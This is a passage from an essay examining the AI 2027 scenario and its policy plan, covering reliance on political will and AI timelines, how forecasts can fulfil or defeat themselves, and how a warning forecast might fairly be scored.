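Friedman raises a more serious objection, that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog made a similar point, that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who has the authority to act and who will comply without enforcement. The plan considers what China would gain by cheating, but it doesn't test whether American voters, Congress and several presidents in a row would keep the agreement. It is therefore best read as a forecast of what could happen if the American government wanted such a deal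 and stuck to it.

The case for the plan also depends on how quickly AI advances. Mowshowitz says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan, and Alexander accepts that his argument fails if AI will bring only modest innovations in the 2040s. The plan could also start too late. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the new government adopts the plan in 2029. By November 2026, the same group thought AI might well surpass top experts before that election.

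That is a reason to have a plan ready early, since writing one takes much less effort than carrying it out. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in a crisis, when governments turn to whatever plausible plan already exists. In the invented example, writing Plan A is part of preparing, whereas adopting it would be acting now.

### When people act on a forecast

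A forecast can affect events, which is called reflexivity, and this can begin with a single influential reader. Axios reports that Vice President J.D. Vance, who wins the 2028 election in *AI 2027*, has read the story. In July 2026, fifteen months after the story was published, Axios wrote that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Nobody has shown that the story contributed to this, and the government had also been responding to Anthropic's Mythos model. But Montgomery and Nelson report that fiction influenced an earlier president, Bill Clinton, who increased spending on biodefense after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise.

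Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, thinks *AI 2027* could do harm by making its future seem inevitable. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she said that it advertised its authors' forecasting skill, told one smooth story and gave readers little idea of how they could change that future. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found it discouraging. By her account, Kokotajlo replied that his group didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence, and that recommendations would come later, when they would make more sense because people understood the default path. Huang thought he underestimated his influence and should have published the recommendations with the scenario. They came more than a year later in *AI 2040*, which also begins with a race between the United States and China.

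A forecast can help to make itself true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. The same could happen with an AI race. Suppose each of ten companies will skip safety tests if it expects most of the others to skip them, and will run them otherwise. A forecast that all ten will skip the tests would come true if they all believed it, and so would a forecast that none will. The first outcome would leave everyone much worse off.

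Other forecasts become wrong because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish a correct election forecast if voters react to it. Suppose a candidate would win 54 percent of the vote without a forecast, but loses a quarter of a point, through sympathy for the underdog, for every point the published forecast is above 50. Publishing a forecast of 54 percent would lower the result to 53, making the forecast wrong, but publishing 53.2 percent would lower the result by 0.8 points to 53.2, as forecast.

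Simon proved that such a number exists as long as the result changes smoothly with the forecast. The result can't be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent, so the two must be equal at some point as the forecast rises from 0 to 100. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar proof the same year. One of their examples was a market in which a forecast of high prices leads producers to supply more, which lowers the price.

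This doesn't tell a forecaster how to find the right number. To calculate it, the pollster has to know how voters will react, and nobody has a record of how governments react to forecasts of superintelligence.

Decisions by a few governments may also be too abrupt for the proof to apply. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 60 percent if governments do nothing and 10 percent if they act, and they act only when a trusted forecaster publishes a figure above 30 percent. If the published figure is above 30 percent, governments act and the true chance is 10 percent. If it is 30 percent or below, they do nothing and the true chance is 60 percent, so no published figure can be right.

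If governments' response is uncertain instead, the published figure can be correct. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent if they act and 60 percent if they don't, and the chance that they act equals the published chance of disaster. If the forecaster publishes 40 percent, the overall chance of disaster is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60, which is 40 percent.

### How to score a warning

A successful warning can look like a bad forecast. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow AI down and superintelligence arrived safely in 2036, the story would have been wrong about almost everything after 2027, but it would have done what its authors hoped. If it instead convinced companies that they had to race, it might look very accurate because it helped cause the disaster it described. A grader can't tell a good forecaster from an influential one, because nobody can observe what would have happened without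 the forecast.

Forecasters can also excuse a failed prediction of disaster by claiming that their warning prevented it. One remedy is to make the forecast conditional, for example by predicting when superintelligence will arrive if no government limits AI training before 2030. If a government does limit it, nobody can score the forecast. The Government Office for Science does something similar by assuming no new British policy. Another remedy is to lodge some forecasts with a trusted third party and publish them only after the forecast date has passed. These test the forecaster's skill fairly because they can't influence anyone, but they also can't warn anyone.

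*AI 2027* has probably had little influence on the events it has been graded on so far, because a story is unlikely to change coding scores or chip purchases much within a few months of its publication. It could have much more influence on the events in its later chapters, where the ending depends on the committee's vote about slowing down. If a real committee ever faces that vote, some of its members will probably have read the story.
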